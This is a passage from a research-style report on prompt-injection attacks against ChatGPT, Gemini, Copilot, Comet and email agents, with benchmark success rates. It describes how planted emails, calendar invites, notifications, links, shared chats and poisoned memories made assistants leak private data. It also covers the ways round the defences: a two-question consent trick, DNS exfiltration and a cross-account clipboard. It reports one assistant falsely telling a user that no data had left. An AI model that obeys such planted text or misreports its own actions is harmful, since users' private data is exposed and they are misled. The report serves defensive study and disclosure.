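To stop attacks of this kind, OpenAI prevented ChatGPT from altering web addresses. ChatGPT could still open an address exactly as it found it, but could no longer add private data to the end. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes how the company's researchers got around this restriction. ChatGPT opened every address unchanged, but the attacker's server could still learn information from the requests it received.

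In the basic version, the attacker sends an email with planted instructions, and the user later asks ChatGPT to do something with Gmail. ChatGPT reads the inbox, follows the instructions and leaks the data through OpenAI's servers before the user has seen the email's content. Like ShadowLeak, the attack only required ChatGPT to be able to read mail and open web pages.

Another version was designed to spread. ChatGPT collected email addresses from the inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which automatically sent the malicious email to each of them. ChatGPT therefore did not need permission to send mail, and the new messages did not come from the victim's account. Two further versions required the victim to give ChatGPT a malicious file, and one of those altered ChatGPT's saved memory.

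This case has better support than most. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, which handles bug reports, and Bugcrowd reproduced it four days later. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December, 81 days after the report. In the meantime, ChatGPT users who had connected Gmail could do little except disconnect it, and they had no public warning to do so.

### The calendar as a way in and a way out

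Also in September 2025, the developer Eito Miyamura posted a video of a calendar attack on ChatGPT. The attacker sent the victim an invitation containing instructions for ChatGPT, and the attack worked even if the victim did not accept it. When the victim asked ChatGPT to help prepare for the day, ChatGPT read the calendar, searched the victim's private email and sent what it found to the attacker's address. The attack used ChatGPT's permission to send email, which ShadowLeak did not need.

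Miyamura's setup relied on a developer mode that most ChatGPT users would not have switched on, and that mode asked the user to approve the assistant's actions. He argued that people would tire of the prompts and approve them without thinking. That is plausible, but Miyamura gave the approval himself in his video, so it can't show how often an unsuspecting user would.

Miggo, an application security company, found a way to use the calendar both to deliver an attack and to extract private data. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent an invitation with instructions in its description. When the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as whether there were any meetings on Tuesday, Gemini gave a harmless answer, but it also summarised that day's private meetings and put the summary in the description of a new event.

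The data stayed inside Google Calendar, where the attacker read it in the new event. Gemini opened no web page and sent no email, so filters that check web addresses are useless against this attack. The attack used only permission to create events, which most people would consider far less dangerous than permission to send mail.

The attack is weaker against consumers because a stranger normally can't see a private person's calendar. Miggo's research head, Liad Eliyahu, said the new event was visible to the attacker "in many enterprise calendar configurations". Colleagues can often see one another's events. To use this attack against the woman in the earlier example, the attacker would need her to share her calendar with him, or need Gemini to invite him to the new event, a step that the published account does not include. A relative or former partner who still has access to a shared family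 calendar is a more realistic threat.

Google confirmed the finding and mitigated it, according to Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026). Dataconomy's *Miggo Security bypasses Google Gemini defenses via calendar invites* (2026) reports that the attack had got past a separate Google model that looks for malicious prompts, because the instructions seemed harmless. Users routinely ask Gemini to summarise a day's meetings and create events.

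An attacker does not always have to hide the text. Ahmed (2026), in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text*, reports an attack in which a fake email thread misled an AI summariser. Removing white-on-white text from emails would have stopped the parcel email attack but not this one.

### Messages that Gemini reads aloud

An Android phone displays part of an incoming message as a notification, and Gemini can read notifications to the user. In *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), the security company SafeBreach describes an attack it carried out through this function. Yair, who co-wrote *Invitation Is All You Need!*, works there. The malicious text could arrive through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, Messenger or an ordinary text message, so the attacker did not need the victim's email address, and calendar settings did not affect the attack.

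The user only had to ask Gemini to read out recent notifications. In the simplest case, the planted text changed what Gemini told the user. For example, Gemini could say that the user's manager had sent a message asking them to upload documents to a particular folder. The attacker didn't have to know the manager's name, because Gemini could take a real sender's name from the other notifications and attribute the false message to that person.

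People often use a voice assistant when they can't look at the phone, such as while driving, to use SafeBreach's example. A driver hears a familiar name in a voice she trusts and can't check a sender's address. As with the false summaries discussed earlier, a confirmation prompt wouldn't help.

Getting Gemini to act was harder, because Google had blocked delayed tool invocation after *Invitation Is All You Need!*. The SafeBreach researcher tried to make Gemini open a window the next time the user said "thanks" or "yes", but every attempt failed. Gemini did open the window if it had first asked the user about it and the user had agreed, so he inferred that Google's check compared the user's reply with Gemini's previous output. He then made Gemini output two questions, of which the user noticed or understood only the harmless one. The user's "yes" to that question counted as consent to the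 other.

Gemini could then control home devices and start a Zoom call that streamed the user's video. It could also save false information to memory and schedule a task to read the user's recent messages every evening. For the Zoom demonstration, SafeBreach set the test phone to connect to a local server instead of its own website, to avoid using the real site for an attack.

These results can be compared only loosely with the earlier estimate that attacking a well-defended Gemini would take specialised hardware and months of preparation, because Google's defences were not identical to the set in that estimate. Still, SafeBreach reported the new attack on 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google's statement, and its researcher had worked out the new check by trial and error. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped the attacks. SafeBreach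 published in June 2026.

### An email that ran as code

Salt Labs, Salt Security's research team, tested Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail and carry out tasks on its own servers. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that Manus recognised the first malicious email and warned the user. But the researchers noticed that Manus had begun to follow the email's instructions before a security mechanism stopped it.

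They therefore disguised the content. Manus decoded it to read it, and in doing so ran a small program that the email contained. It warned the user only afterwards. Reading an email should not have required running anything, but Manus had a tool for running code and used it on text from a stranger.

The program was a harmless test statement. Salt Labs showed that a stranger's code could run in Manus's working environment, which could be very serious if that environment also gives access to the user's connected accounts. TechRadar does not report that the researchers took any Gmail data or accessed a token. The researchers disclosed the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays people who report security problems, and said the attack no longer works.

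### What a demonstration can establish

The main value of these reports is that one recorded success on the real product is enough to show that an assistant can leak email through a calendar invitation, even if the company denies it. The reports concern products that people were using, with the safeguards in place at the time, so the usual objection that a laboratory model differs from the real product does not apply. When the vendor confirms the flaw, or an outside party reproduces it as Bugcrowd did with ZombieAgent, there is little reason to doubt that the attack path existed. Miyamura's video does not have that kind of support.

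The 100% success rate that Radware reports for ShadowLeak could be based on five tests or fifty. An attack that works 55% of the time will succeed every time in about one in twenty series of five tests, so five successes would be compatible with a fairly unreliable attack. Fifty successes in a row would be unlikely unless the true rate was around 94% or higher.

Even if the researchers ran many tests, the results would apply only to the version of the attack they kept after discarding failures, and to the user request they chose. In ShadowLeak, the user asked the agent to read and check every source that might be relevant. Someone who asked only for the time of a meeting might have been safer.

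The reports are not a sound basis for ranking products either. Gemini and ChatGPT appear most often in this section, and Claude does not appear. Attacks may have failed more often against Claude, or researchers may have concentrated on the products with the most users. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so nobody can count them.

Some accounts report actual harm without evidence. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, states that thefts "had already occurred" before OpenAI's fix. Radware describes only its own demonstrations, so the summary appears to misreport a test as actual theft.

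TechRepublic's *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* reports that the researchers found no evidence of real-world use of the notification attack. This is only mildly reassuring, because attacks on assistants can be hard for outsiders to detect. A victim of ShadowLeak, for example, would have seen a normal research report and an innocent-looking email, and her computer would have recorded nothing unusual. The request that sent out her data would have left traces on OpenAI's servers and the attacker's, which outside researchers cannot inspect.

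## Demonstrated attacks through links, shared chats and saved memories

An attacker who emails instructions to a user has to wait for the user's assistant to read them. If the attacker can get the user to click a link, continue a shared conversation or paste in a prompt, the instructions directly enter a session where the user is already signed in. The user doesn't have to grant any permissions, as they would on a malicious application's consent screen, because the assistant uses the access it already has.

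### An older attack on signed-in browsers

Cross-site request forgery is an old attack on websites. If the woman is signed in to a shop in one browser tab and opens an attacker's page in another, that page can make her browser send the shop a request, for instance to change her delivery address. Browsers traditionally attached the shop's cookie, a piece of data that shows she has signed in, to every request to the shop, whichever page caused it. Because the cookie was valid, the shop would change the address. The browser was the confused deputy because it used her authority on the attacker's behalf.

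Websites now commonly put an unpredictable value in their forms and reject requests that lack it. The attacker's page can't read that value, so it can't forge a complete request. Many browsers also withhold some cookies from requests that begin on another site.

Several assistants accept a request inside a web address, so a button or bookmark can open the assistant with a question already filled in. If the assistant also runs that question automatically, anyone can write a link that contains their own instructions. When a user clicks the link, the assistant's genuine website opens in the user's own session and runs the request as though the user had typed it.

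This can do more harm than the attack on the shop. Browsers normally prevent one website from reading another's pages, so the attacker could change her delivery address but not see her past orders. An assistant can read her private data and then send it to him. A forged request to a shop must also match something the shop's website already does, whereas an assistant accepts almost any request expressed in words.

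In the formula for an email assistant's decision context, the link adds to I_u, the user's instruction, whereas the parcel email could add only to M_t, the mailbox content. Training a model to treat emails as untrusted therefore doesn't solve the problem of malicious links, because the model receives the attacker's words as the user's own.

### One click on a Microsoft link

*Reprompt*, by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack through a link on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The link opened the real Copilot website, so the victim had no misspelled address or fake sign-in page to notice. Copilot ran the request in the link when the page loaded.

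Copilot had two relevant protections. It usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove private details from an address before opening it. Varonis got past the refusal by presenting the request as a harmless puzzle. Varonis then found that Copilot removed private details only from the first request for a page. In one test, Copilot removed a made-up secret phrase from the address on its first attempt but sent it on the second.

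The link contained only the attacker's first request. Each time Copilot opened a page on the attacker's server, the server replied with the next request, so inspecting the link afterwards would not have revealed everything the attacker asked for. Varonis had Copilot send the user's name, the time, the user's location, what it had learned about the user, and a summary of the last conversation. The exchange continued even if the user closed the Copilot tab.

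Reprompt worked without connectors, so it also exposed people who had never linked a mailbox. Varonis suggests that an attacker could ask for a summary of the files a user had opened that day, but in the steps it describes, the attacker took only what Copilot itself knew about the user and nothing from Gmail or OneDrive.

Varonis reported the Reprompt flaw to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web. Underhill (2026) reported the fix on 14 January in *Microsoft Copilot Reprompt Attack Enables Stealthy Data Exfiltration*. Reprompt did not affect the business version of Copilot, but Varonis later found a similar attack there.

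When that January news came out, Microsoft already had a report of another one-click attack on Copilot Personal. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how the researchers found the attack by asking Copilot why a link could not run a request automatically. Copilot refused to help, but one of its explanations for refusing revealed an undocumented setting that was supposed to be disabled. When the researchers added the setting to a link, the request ran automatically instead of waiting in the text box for the user to press Enter.

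Unlike Reprompt, CoSnitch reached the user's connected accounts. Copilot could search Gmail, Google Drive, Google Calendar or OneDrive, put the results in a web address and open that address on the attacker's server. Varonis' sample request is only for the address of the latest email's sender, but in its step-by-step account of the theft, Copilot finds an email that contains a password, encodes the email's text in a web address and opens that address. The attacker then decodes the password from the server's log.

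Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the patches on 18 August 2026. United Nations University gives the flaw's severity as 8.8 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale. Varonis found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack.

### The same click in an AI browser

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a built-in assistant that can connect to Gmail and Google Calendar. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported that LayerX, a browser security company, had discovered an attack on Comet called CometJacking. The attack again used a link containing a request for the assistant, along with a setting that made the assistant consult its memory of the user instead of searching the web.

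Comet could then gather the user's data and run a short program to send it to the attacker. Perplexity's check to stop sensitive data from leaving did not detect the data once Comet had converted it into another text format. The user saw what looked like an ordinary question to the assistant.

LayerX describes the attack's reach in two ways. Its summary refers to material that Comet had already handled, such as an email it had helped to rewrite or a meeting it had scheduled. Its account of the tests describes a link that made Comet open the connected email account and copy every message. For someone who had used the assistant only for a few drafts, the attack would expose just those drafts if the summary is right, but the whole mailbox if the description of the test is right.

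LayerX reported the attack on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". The evidence for this attack is therefore weaker than the evidence for Reprompt, which Microsoft confirmed and patched. But Perplexity's reply isn't a convincing rebuttal, since LayerX had filed specific claims about stolen mail and calendar entries that Perplexity could have tested.

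### A closed room with a working directory service

ChatGPT can write and run small programs, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a container, an isolated computing environment on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI had blocked ordinary internet connections from these containers so that a program handling someone's tax records could not send them anywhere.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the container could still send data out through DNS, the internet's directory service. Before a computer contacts a website, it uses DNS to look up the site's numerical address. The request passes from server to server until it reaches one responsible for the site's name, and whoever owns the name can run that server and log the requests. A program can therefore put private data in a name and look it up, which delivers the data to the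 owner's log without the program ever connecting to a website.

A domain name holds only about 250 characters, so sending a long document takes many lookups. An attacker can avoid many of these lookups by taking the model's conclusions instead of the document. Check Point Research demonstrated this with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that someone else has set up with their own instructions and files. This one acted as a personal doctor. The user described some symptoms and uploaded laboratory results that included the patient's name. The GPT gave an ordinary-looking assessment, while the attacker's server received the name and the assessment.

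People who build custom GPTs are not supposed to see other users' conversations. When a GPT sends data to an outside service through the official route, ChatGPT shows the user the destination and the data and asks for permission. Here the user saw no such dialog. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. Check Point Research explains that the model operated on the assumption that the container could not send data out, so it did not treat the lookups as an external transfer. A user who suspects a leak therefore can't rely on the assistant's denial.

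A user could also start the attack without a custom GPT, by pasting a malicious prompt into an ordinary chat, after which each new message might leak. Check Point Research points out that many websites recommend prompts for better results, and that people would have a reason to accept a long, strange-looking prompt if it promised to unlock paid features for free. The researchers showed that the attack worked once the prompt was in the chat, but they did not measure how many people would paste it.

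Replies to the lookups could also carry commands into the container. The attacker could then run programs there without going through the model, so the model's refusals and safety checks did not apply.

Check Point Research demonstrated the attack on conversations and uploaded files, and did not take anything from a connected mailbox. Connected data was probably vulnerable too, because the attack could leak ChatGPT's answers. If a user with a connected calendar had asked about her week in an affected chat, the attack could have leaked her appointments.

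OpenAI told the researchers that it had already found the underlying problem itself. It finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026, before the report appeared on 30 March.

### Two accounts and a shared clipboard

CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Check Point Research found another attack path in June 2026 and published it on 8 September. The data went from the victim's ChatGPT account to the attacker's without having to leave OpenAI's systems.

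The containers could not download packages, the ready-made software that programs often depend on, from the internet, so OpenAI supplied packages through an internal service, an instance of JFrog Artifactory. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that containers could attach notes to items in this service, and that a container from one account could read notes written by a container from another. Containers that could not contact each other directly could therefore pass messages through the service, which Check Point Research called a "shared clipboard".

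The attacker had to get an instruction into the victim's session before the clipboard could expose any mail. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways to do this: a prompt that the victim pastes in, a custom GPT, or a shared conversation. ChatGPT users can share a chat by link, and someone who opens the link can continue the conversation.

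1. The attacker prepares a conversation, perhaps about holiday plans, that includes an instruction to check the clipboard for tasks. He sends her the link.
2. She opens it and asks an ordinary question about the holiday. The conversation now runs in her account, with her connectors.
3. ChatGPT answers her question. In the same turn, it also reads the attacker's task from the clipboard, which tells it to find certain emails in her Gmail.
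4. ChatGPT writes the emails to the clipboard, and the attacker's own ChatGPT session collects them.

The hidden task started only when the victim sent a message in the chat. In the demonstration, one ordinary message led ChatGPT to retrieve email data from the victim's Gmail and send it to the attacker. He needed neither her password nor a server of his own to receive the data. How much he could take depended on which services she had connected. According to InfoCom's *Έρευνα της Check Point αποκαλύπτει κρυφό κανάλι στο ChatGPT* (2026), these could include Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and the code-hosting service GitHub.

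Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026) reports that a small label, "Talked to Gmail", appeared with the answer. It appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, so it could alert the victim to the theft but not prevent it. The label was out of place next to an answer about a holiday, so she could have noticed the theft if she saw the label and knew what it meant. It would have meant little to someone who had just asked about her email.

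eSecurity Planet recommends ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting. A request for approval to read Gmail in the middle of a chat about hotels might well have made her stop. eSecurity Planet does not report any test of the attack under that setting, and the request would have looked normal in a chat about her week.

The channel had stopped working by the time Check Point Research finished its report, and OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the internal service involved. The attack threatened only people who had let the attacker's instruction into their session, and it could reach their Gmail only if they had connected Gmail to ChatGPT. Some headlines wrongly suggested that any ChatGPT user could open a stranger's inbox.

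OpenAI had dealt with a milder isolation failure before. *ChatGPT*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, showed that all the custom GPTs a person used shared one container, so a malicious GPT could read or overwrite files that the person had given to another GPT. Each user still had a separate container, whereas the 2026 flaw let data cross between users' accounts. OpenAI fixed the earlier flaw in May 2024.

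### Why a planted memory outlasts the conversation

In the attacks described so far, the attacker's words are in a link, a prompt or a chat. Assistants can also save facts about a user for later conversations. If the woman mentions that her son is allergic to nuts, ChatGPT may save this and use it when she asks for a recipe a month later. Memory is on by default, and ChatGPT can save something without being explicitly asked.

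*HackedGPT*, published by the security company Tenable in November 2025, explains that ChatGPT stored each saved memory as text and added it to the system prompt in every conversation. A memory planted by an attacker therefore became part of P_sys in the decision context, alongside OpenAI's own rules. The attacker had to fool the assistant only once, and the user did not have to open the attacker's page or email again.

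OpenAI had tried to keep strangers' text away from users' saved memories. A separate model, which Tenable calls SearchGPT, read web pages for ChatGPT and had no access to the user's memories or conversation. But SearchGPT returned its summaries to ChatGPT. Tenable placed instructions in a comment under a blog post and asked ChatGPT to summarise the post. SearchGPT followed those instructions and ended its summary with a new instruction, which ChatGPT then read as part of the conversation. Gemini's Calendar agent had passed planted text to its orchestrator in much the same way.

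The new instruction told ChatGPT to save a memory that the user wanted every response to include certain elements, which would carry private information to the attacker. ChatGPT kept including them in later conversations, so the leak continued for as long as the memory existed. One version of Radware's ZombieAgent also altered saved memory.

To get the data out, the attacker had to bypass a separate check. OpenAI's software inspected most links and images before ChatGPT displayed them and left out any it judged unsafe. It trusted every address at bing.com, including the links Bing uses to forward people from its search results to other websites. The attacker could not write data into these fixed links, but he could spell out information a little at a time by choosing which links appeared and in what order. Rehberger found a similar weakness. In Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT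 Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, he leaked a user's memories and chat history through a Microsoft domain that the check trusted, although anyone can rent storage there and read the access logs.

Tenable demonstrated the memory attack on ChatGPT 4o, an older model, and several of its other attacks on both 4o and GPT-5. OpenAI fixed some of the faults with Tenable's help, but not all. HackedGPT is therefore good evidence that one planted memory entry could leak data from later sessions, but weaker evidence about the models people use in 2026.

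CoSnitch provides more recent evidence from Copilot. Varonis hid instructions in a web page and asked Copilot to summarise it. Copilot returned a normal summary but also saved the attacker's text to memory. In one example, Copilot later told the user that a known security flaw posed no risk. Varonis also warns that such an entry could make Copilot forward its answers to an attacker, but the memory tests it describes showed only a changed answer, not continuing theft.

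The usual responses to a break-in do not remove a planted memory. According to Varonis, changing the password, ending all sessions and setting up the device again do not clear Copilot's memory. Deleting the malicious page or email doesn't help either, because the assistant keeps its own copy of the instruction. The user has to find the entry in the assistant's memory settings and delete it. ChatGPT has offered a similar list in its settings, where users can delete saved memories individually or all at once.

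A planted memory is easy to delete, but a user may not think to look for it. In Tenable's test, ChatGPT displayed a short "Memory updated" notice when it saved the entry, and a user who opened the notice then could have read what was stored. Months later, she would have to look through a list she may not know exists. An instruction to include web links in every answer would stand out, but a false, plausible statement, such as a new phone number for her bank, might not. If she can't tell which entries are her own, clearing the whole list is safer than guessing, and she loses only some convenience. Deleting the conversation in which the entry arose is also safer, because assistants may draw on old chats as well as saved memories. In Reprompt, for instance, Copilot could summarise the user's last conversation.

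### Faults in the model and faults in the software

In most of these attacks, a model followed instructions it should have refused, and ordinary software then gave the attacker access to private data or a way to send it out.

| Attack | What the model did | What the software allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Accepted a pretext for opening the attacker's address and followed the replies | A link ran a request without a keypress, and a check covered only the first attempt |
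| CoSnitch | Saved instructions from a web page to memory | A supposedly disabled setting still ran requests from links |
| CometJacking | Gathered private data and sent it out | A link could direct the assistant to memory, and a check missed converted data |
| DNS lookups, March 2026 | Followed instructions to leak the conversation | A closed container could still use the directory service |
| Shared clipboard, September 2026 | Carried out a hidden task beside the visible one | Different accounts' containers could use the same storage |
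| HackedGPT | Followed a blog comment and saved a memory | A link check trusted every bing.com address |

Programmers can repair a software fault completely once they know about it. For example, if a link can only fill in the text box, it can't run anything until the user presses Enter. Attackers also can't reword a prompt to bring back a shared service that OpenAI has shut down. Engineers can test such a repair by trying the forbidden action and checking that it fails.

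Each software fix closes one route, but no such fix removes a model's tendency to follow planted instructions, so an attacker can still steer the model towards another route. OpenAI closed the DNS route in February 2026, and by June Check Point Research had found another through the shared clipboard.

Software faults can also go unfixed for a long time, even though they are easier to repair. Microsoft took about eight months to patch CoSnitch. Rehberger found that some ways around ChatGPT's link check still worked long after he reported them to OpenAI in October 2024.

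These repairs would still be needed with a better model. A model that never followed instructions in emails could still obey a malicious link, because the software presents the link's text as the user's request. Varonis recommends that vendors treat text from links as untrusted from arrival until the task ends, including in any follow-up requests. The software could then at least label the text as untrusted when it passes it to the model.

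Memory needs a similar limit. HackedGPT and CoSnitch both depended on an assistant that could read a stranger's page and then write to the user's saved memories. David C of the NCSC endorses a rule that an assistant's privileges should drop to the level of whoever wrote the text it is processing. The author of a blog comment has no right to edit the woman's saved memories, so when the assistant has just read external content, software outside the model could block changes to them, or show her the exact entry and ask for her approval.

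## How often attacks succeed in controlled tests

Researchers have shown that attacks on released assistants can work, but few have measured how often. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. In tests published in 2026, the rate for planted instructions ranges from zero to 85%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the testers asked the assistant to do, how hard they attacked it, and what they counted as an attempt.

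### A simulated inbox

Many of the figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates the services an assistant works in. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it with 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. Version 1.2.1 is larger, with 949 combinations of user and attacker tasks, according to *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 560 belong to Workspace, the part that simulates email, a calendar and cloud storage. The other parts cover banking, travel and the messaging service Slack.

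*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes how a test runs. The user might ask the assistant to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader. One of the simulated emails contains a placeholder, which the tester replaces with the attacker's instruction, such as sending the calendar to an outside server. The model searches, reads and sends email by calling functions that act on the simulated mailbox. Ordinary code then checks the mailbox for evidence that the attack succeeded, such as a message sent to the attacker, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

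AgentDojo also checks whether the assistant finished the user's task. Without that check, a model that refused every request would look perfectly secure.

Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, ran recent models on all four parts of AgentDojo. They measured success after one attempt and after three, with a different planted instruction each time. They first used the benchmark's own attacks, which are designed to make the assistant do something unrelated to the user's request, such as changing the account password while setting up a payment. These almost always failed. Claude Opus 5 followed 0.7% of them on a single attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.8%.

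Gong and colleagues then tested planted instructions that were closer to what the user wanted. In one banking task, the user wants to schedule a regular payment of 50, and the planted instruction is to change the amount to 51 or to schedule the payment a day late. The table gives the success rates after one attempt and after three.

| Model | Unrelated action | Harmful change close to the task | Error close to the task |
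|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% / 1.5% | 1.4% / 2.8% | 3.4% / 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% / 1.5% | 2.1% / 4.1% | 5.4% / 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% / 1.5% | 3.5% / 8.3% | 6.2% / 16.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% / 2.3% | 2.1% / 5.7% | 13.7% / 32.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% / 4.4% | 5.7% / 12.8% | 13.1% / 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% / 5.9% | 4.2% / 8.3% | 16.4% / 32.2% |

A payment that goes out a day late is of little use to a thief, so the last column is less alarming than it looks. The first two columns matter more for a stranger who wants the woman's bank statement. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because an unrelated action counted only if it changed the simulated account, whereas the other two kinds only required the right function call with the right details. The samples are small too. A rate of 0.7% probably represents one success in about 140 attempts, so the differences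 between the best models in the first column mean very little.

The same pattern appears on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with shopping, software-development and everyday tasks. Unrelated commands never succeeded against Claude Opus 5, even with three attempts, but instructions to make errors closely related to the task succeeded in 16.5% of cases. A low success rate for the standard AgentDojo attacks therefore mainly shows that a model can recognise commands unrelated to the user's request.

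### An email that reports a fault

Wu and colleagues based their attack on email on the same weakness. Their attacker knows the victim's email address and nothing else. He can send mail to it, but he has no password and no control over the victim's device, the mail server or the assistant's software. He pursues one of four goals:

- to have private billing information sent to him
- to send a phishing message from the victim's account to one of her contacts
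- to make the assistant give her a false answer
- to clutter her mailbox with drafts or delete her mail

The researchers built email assistants with four widely used frameworks (software kits for making agents) and ran each on six models. For each combination of the four goals and six models, they generated five malicious emails and tried each on all four frameworks, for a total of 480 trials. They judged success by what happened in the test accounts, such as whether the billing email arrived in the attacker's inbox. They ran the same number of trials for each older method.

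| Kind of malicious email | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain command | 4.58% |
| Three other standard templates for commands | 5.42% to 8.13% |
| String of characters found by automated search (GCG) | 5.00% |
| Text that a language model wrote freely for the goal | 14.38% |
| Text that a language model wrote in the role of a mail administrator | 22.50% |
| Text that a language model refined over many rounds (PAIR, TAP) | 26.04%, 33.13% |
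| False notice about the state of the mailbox | 73.54% |

The paper's abstract compares the 73.54% success rate with 4.58% to 8.13% for the simple templates. TAP, the best older method, is a fairer comparison at 33.13%. Even that figure may understate what TAP can do, because Wu and colleagues refined the TAP emails against Vicuna-13B, an old open model, and then used them unchanged on much newer ones. An attacker who refined them against GPT-5.2 might have done better.

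The false notice works better than an open command because the assistant treats the harmful action as a repair that the user's task requires. Real mail systems send notices about full mailboxes and failed deliveries, so responding to them looks like part of an email assistant's job. The assistants accepted the notice as true because their software didn't check it against the mail provider's own records.

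To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues removed one element of the email at a time. Without the false fault, the success rate fell to 23.13%, about the same as for emails that merely sounded like a mail administrator. Without the explanation linking the fault to the harmful action, it fell to 40.42%. Two reviewers also read the models' visible reasoning in all 353 successful attacks and found that the model had always accepted the fault as real and tried to repair it. This is weaker evidence than the removal test, because the emails encouraged that reasoning and a model's written reasoning does not always show what caused its action.

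Attacks succeeded more than half the time against all six models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant, with an attack success rate of 57.5%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro at 65% and GPT-5.2 at 72.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least resistant at 85%. Attacks succeeded most often when the goal was a false answer (79.17%) and least often when it was a phishing message (67.5%).

In 48 of the 127 failed attacks, the assistant treated the notice as suspicious or did not accept the proposed repair. It refused outright in only 16, and in another 12 it stopped to ask for confirmation or further authorisation. Most of the rest failed for less reassuring reasons, such as the assistant completing only part of the theft or calling the wrong tool.

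### Sixty-three applications on live mailboxes

Wu and colleagues also tested 63 existing email applications on live mail services, using their own accounts and invented data. For safety, they tried only to steal billing information, and they counted how many emails they needed for the first success. They eventually succeeded against every application.

The paper reports 870 tests. In 378 of them, each application ran with Gmail and each of the six models. In the other 492, the applications ran with GPT-5.2 and up to ten mail services. Both groups include the 63 tests that combined GPT-5.2 with Gmail, so there were 807 different tests.

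The result of 63 out of 63 shows that no application withstood repeated attempts, but it does not measure how often a single email works. In the Gmail tests, the researchers needed 696 emails for 378 successes, an average of 1.84 each, so about 54% of the emails worked. With GPT-5.2 the success rate was 52%, compared with 80% for the same goal in the controlled trials. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was 42%, compared with 60%. The live applications were therefore harder to attack than the assistants the researchers had built, but they were still easy to attack.

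Six of the 63 applications require the user's approval for sensitive operations, yet the paper counts these as hijacked too. Since the goal involved sending mail, someone presumably gave that approval during testing. If so, the results for those six don't show whether a real user would have approved.

Wu and colleagues withhold the names of the 63 applications and do not say how many are consumer products. They found the applications through GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers publish software and models. Fifty have both an official website or similar page and a history of published versions, so most are more than abandoned experiments. Each application ran on models from six competing companies in turn, so ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude's own app are almost certainly not among them, although the study does cover the models behind some of these products.

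The researchers informed 67 suppliers of the risk, and 22 acknowledged it: all four framework developers and 18 of the 63 application makers. The reports led to 16 entries in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software flaws. The flaws were still open when the paper appeared, so Wu and colleagues left out the entry numbers. The acknowledgements are good evidence that the weakness exists, but they don't confirm the success rates.

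### What 464 attackers achieved

Researchers who write their own attacks may miss ones that other people would think of. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition held by the security company Gray Swan AI, with a $40,000 prize pool. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, or about 585 per participant. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

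In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant controlled part of a marketing email in the inbox and had to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the assistant carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Participants could see the assistant's response and try again before submitting an attack for judging.

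The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both 2025 models. Participants succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted, but against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. When the organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound because participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker usually has to guess both. However, the rates include every failed draft of an attack. When the organisers retried successful attacks on the same Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again. An attacker who has finished experimenting sends the version that worked, so the success rate of those emails could be far higher than 0.5%.

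An attacker may not need to know which assistant the victim uses. The organisers took the 44 collected attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on every other model. Between 44% and 81% of them worked, depending on the model. Attacks that had worked on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest.

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, and the Claude and GPT models had notably low attack success rates. The organisers hid the models' names from participants and shuffled them for each person, so participants are unlikely to have deliberately favoured particular models.

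### What repetition does to a low rate

A stranger can send more than one email. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

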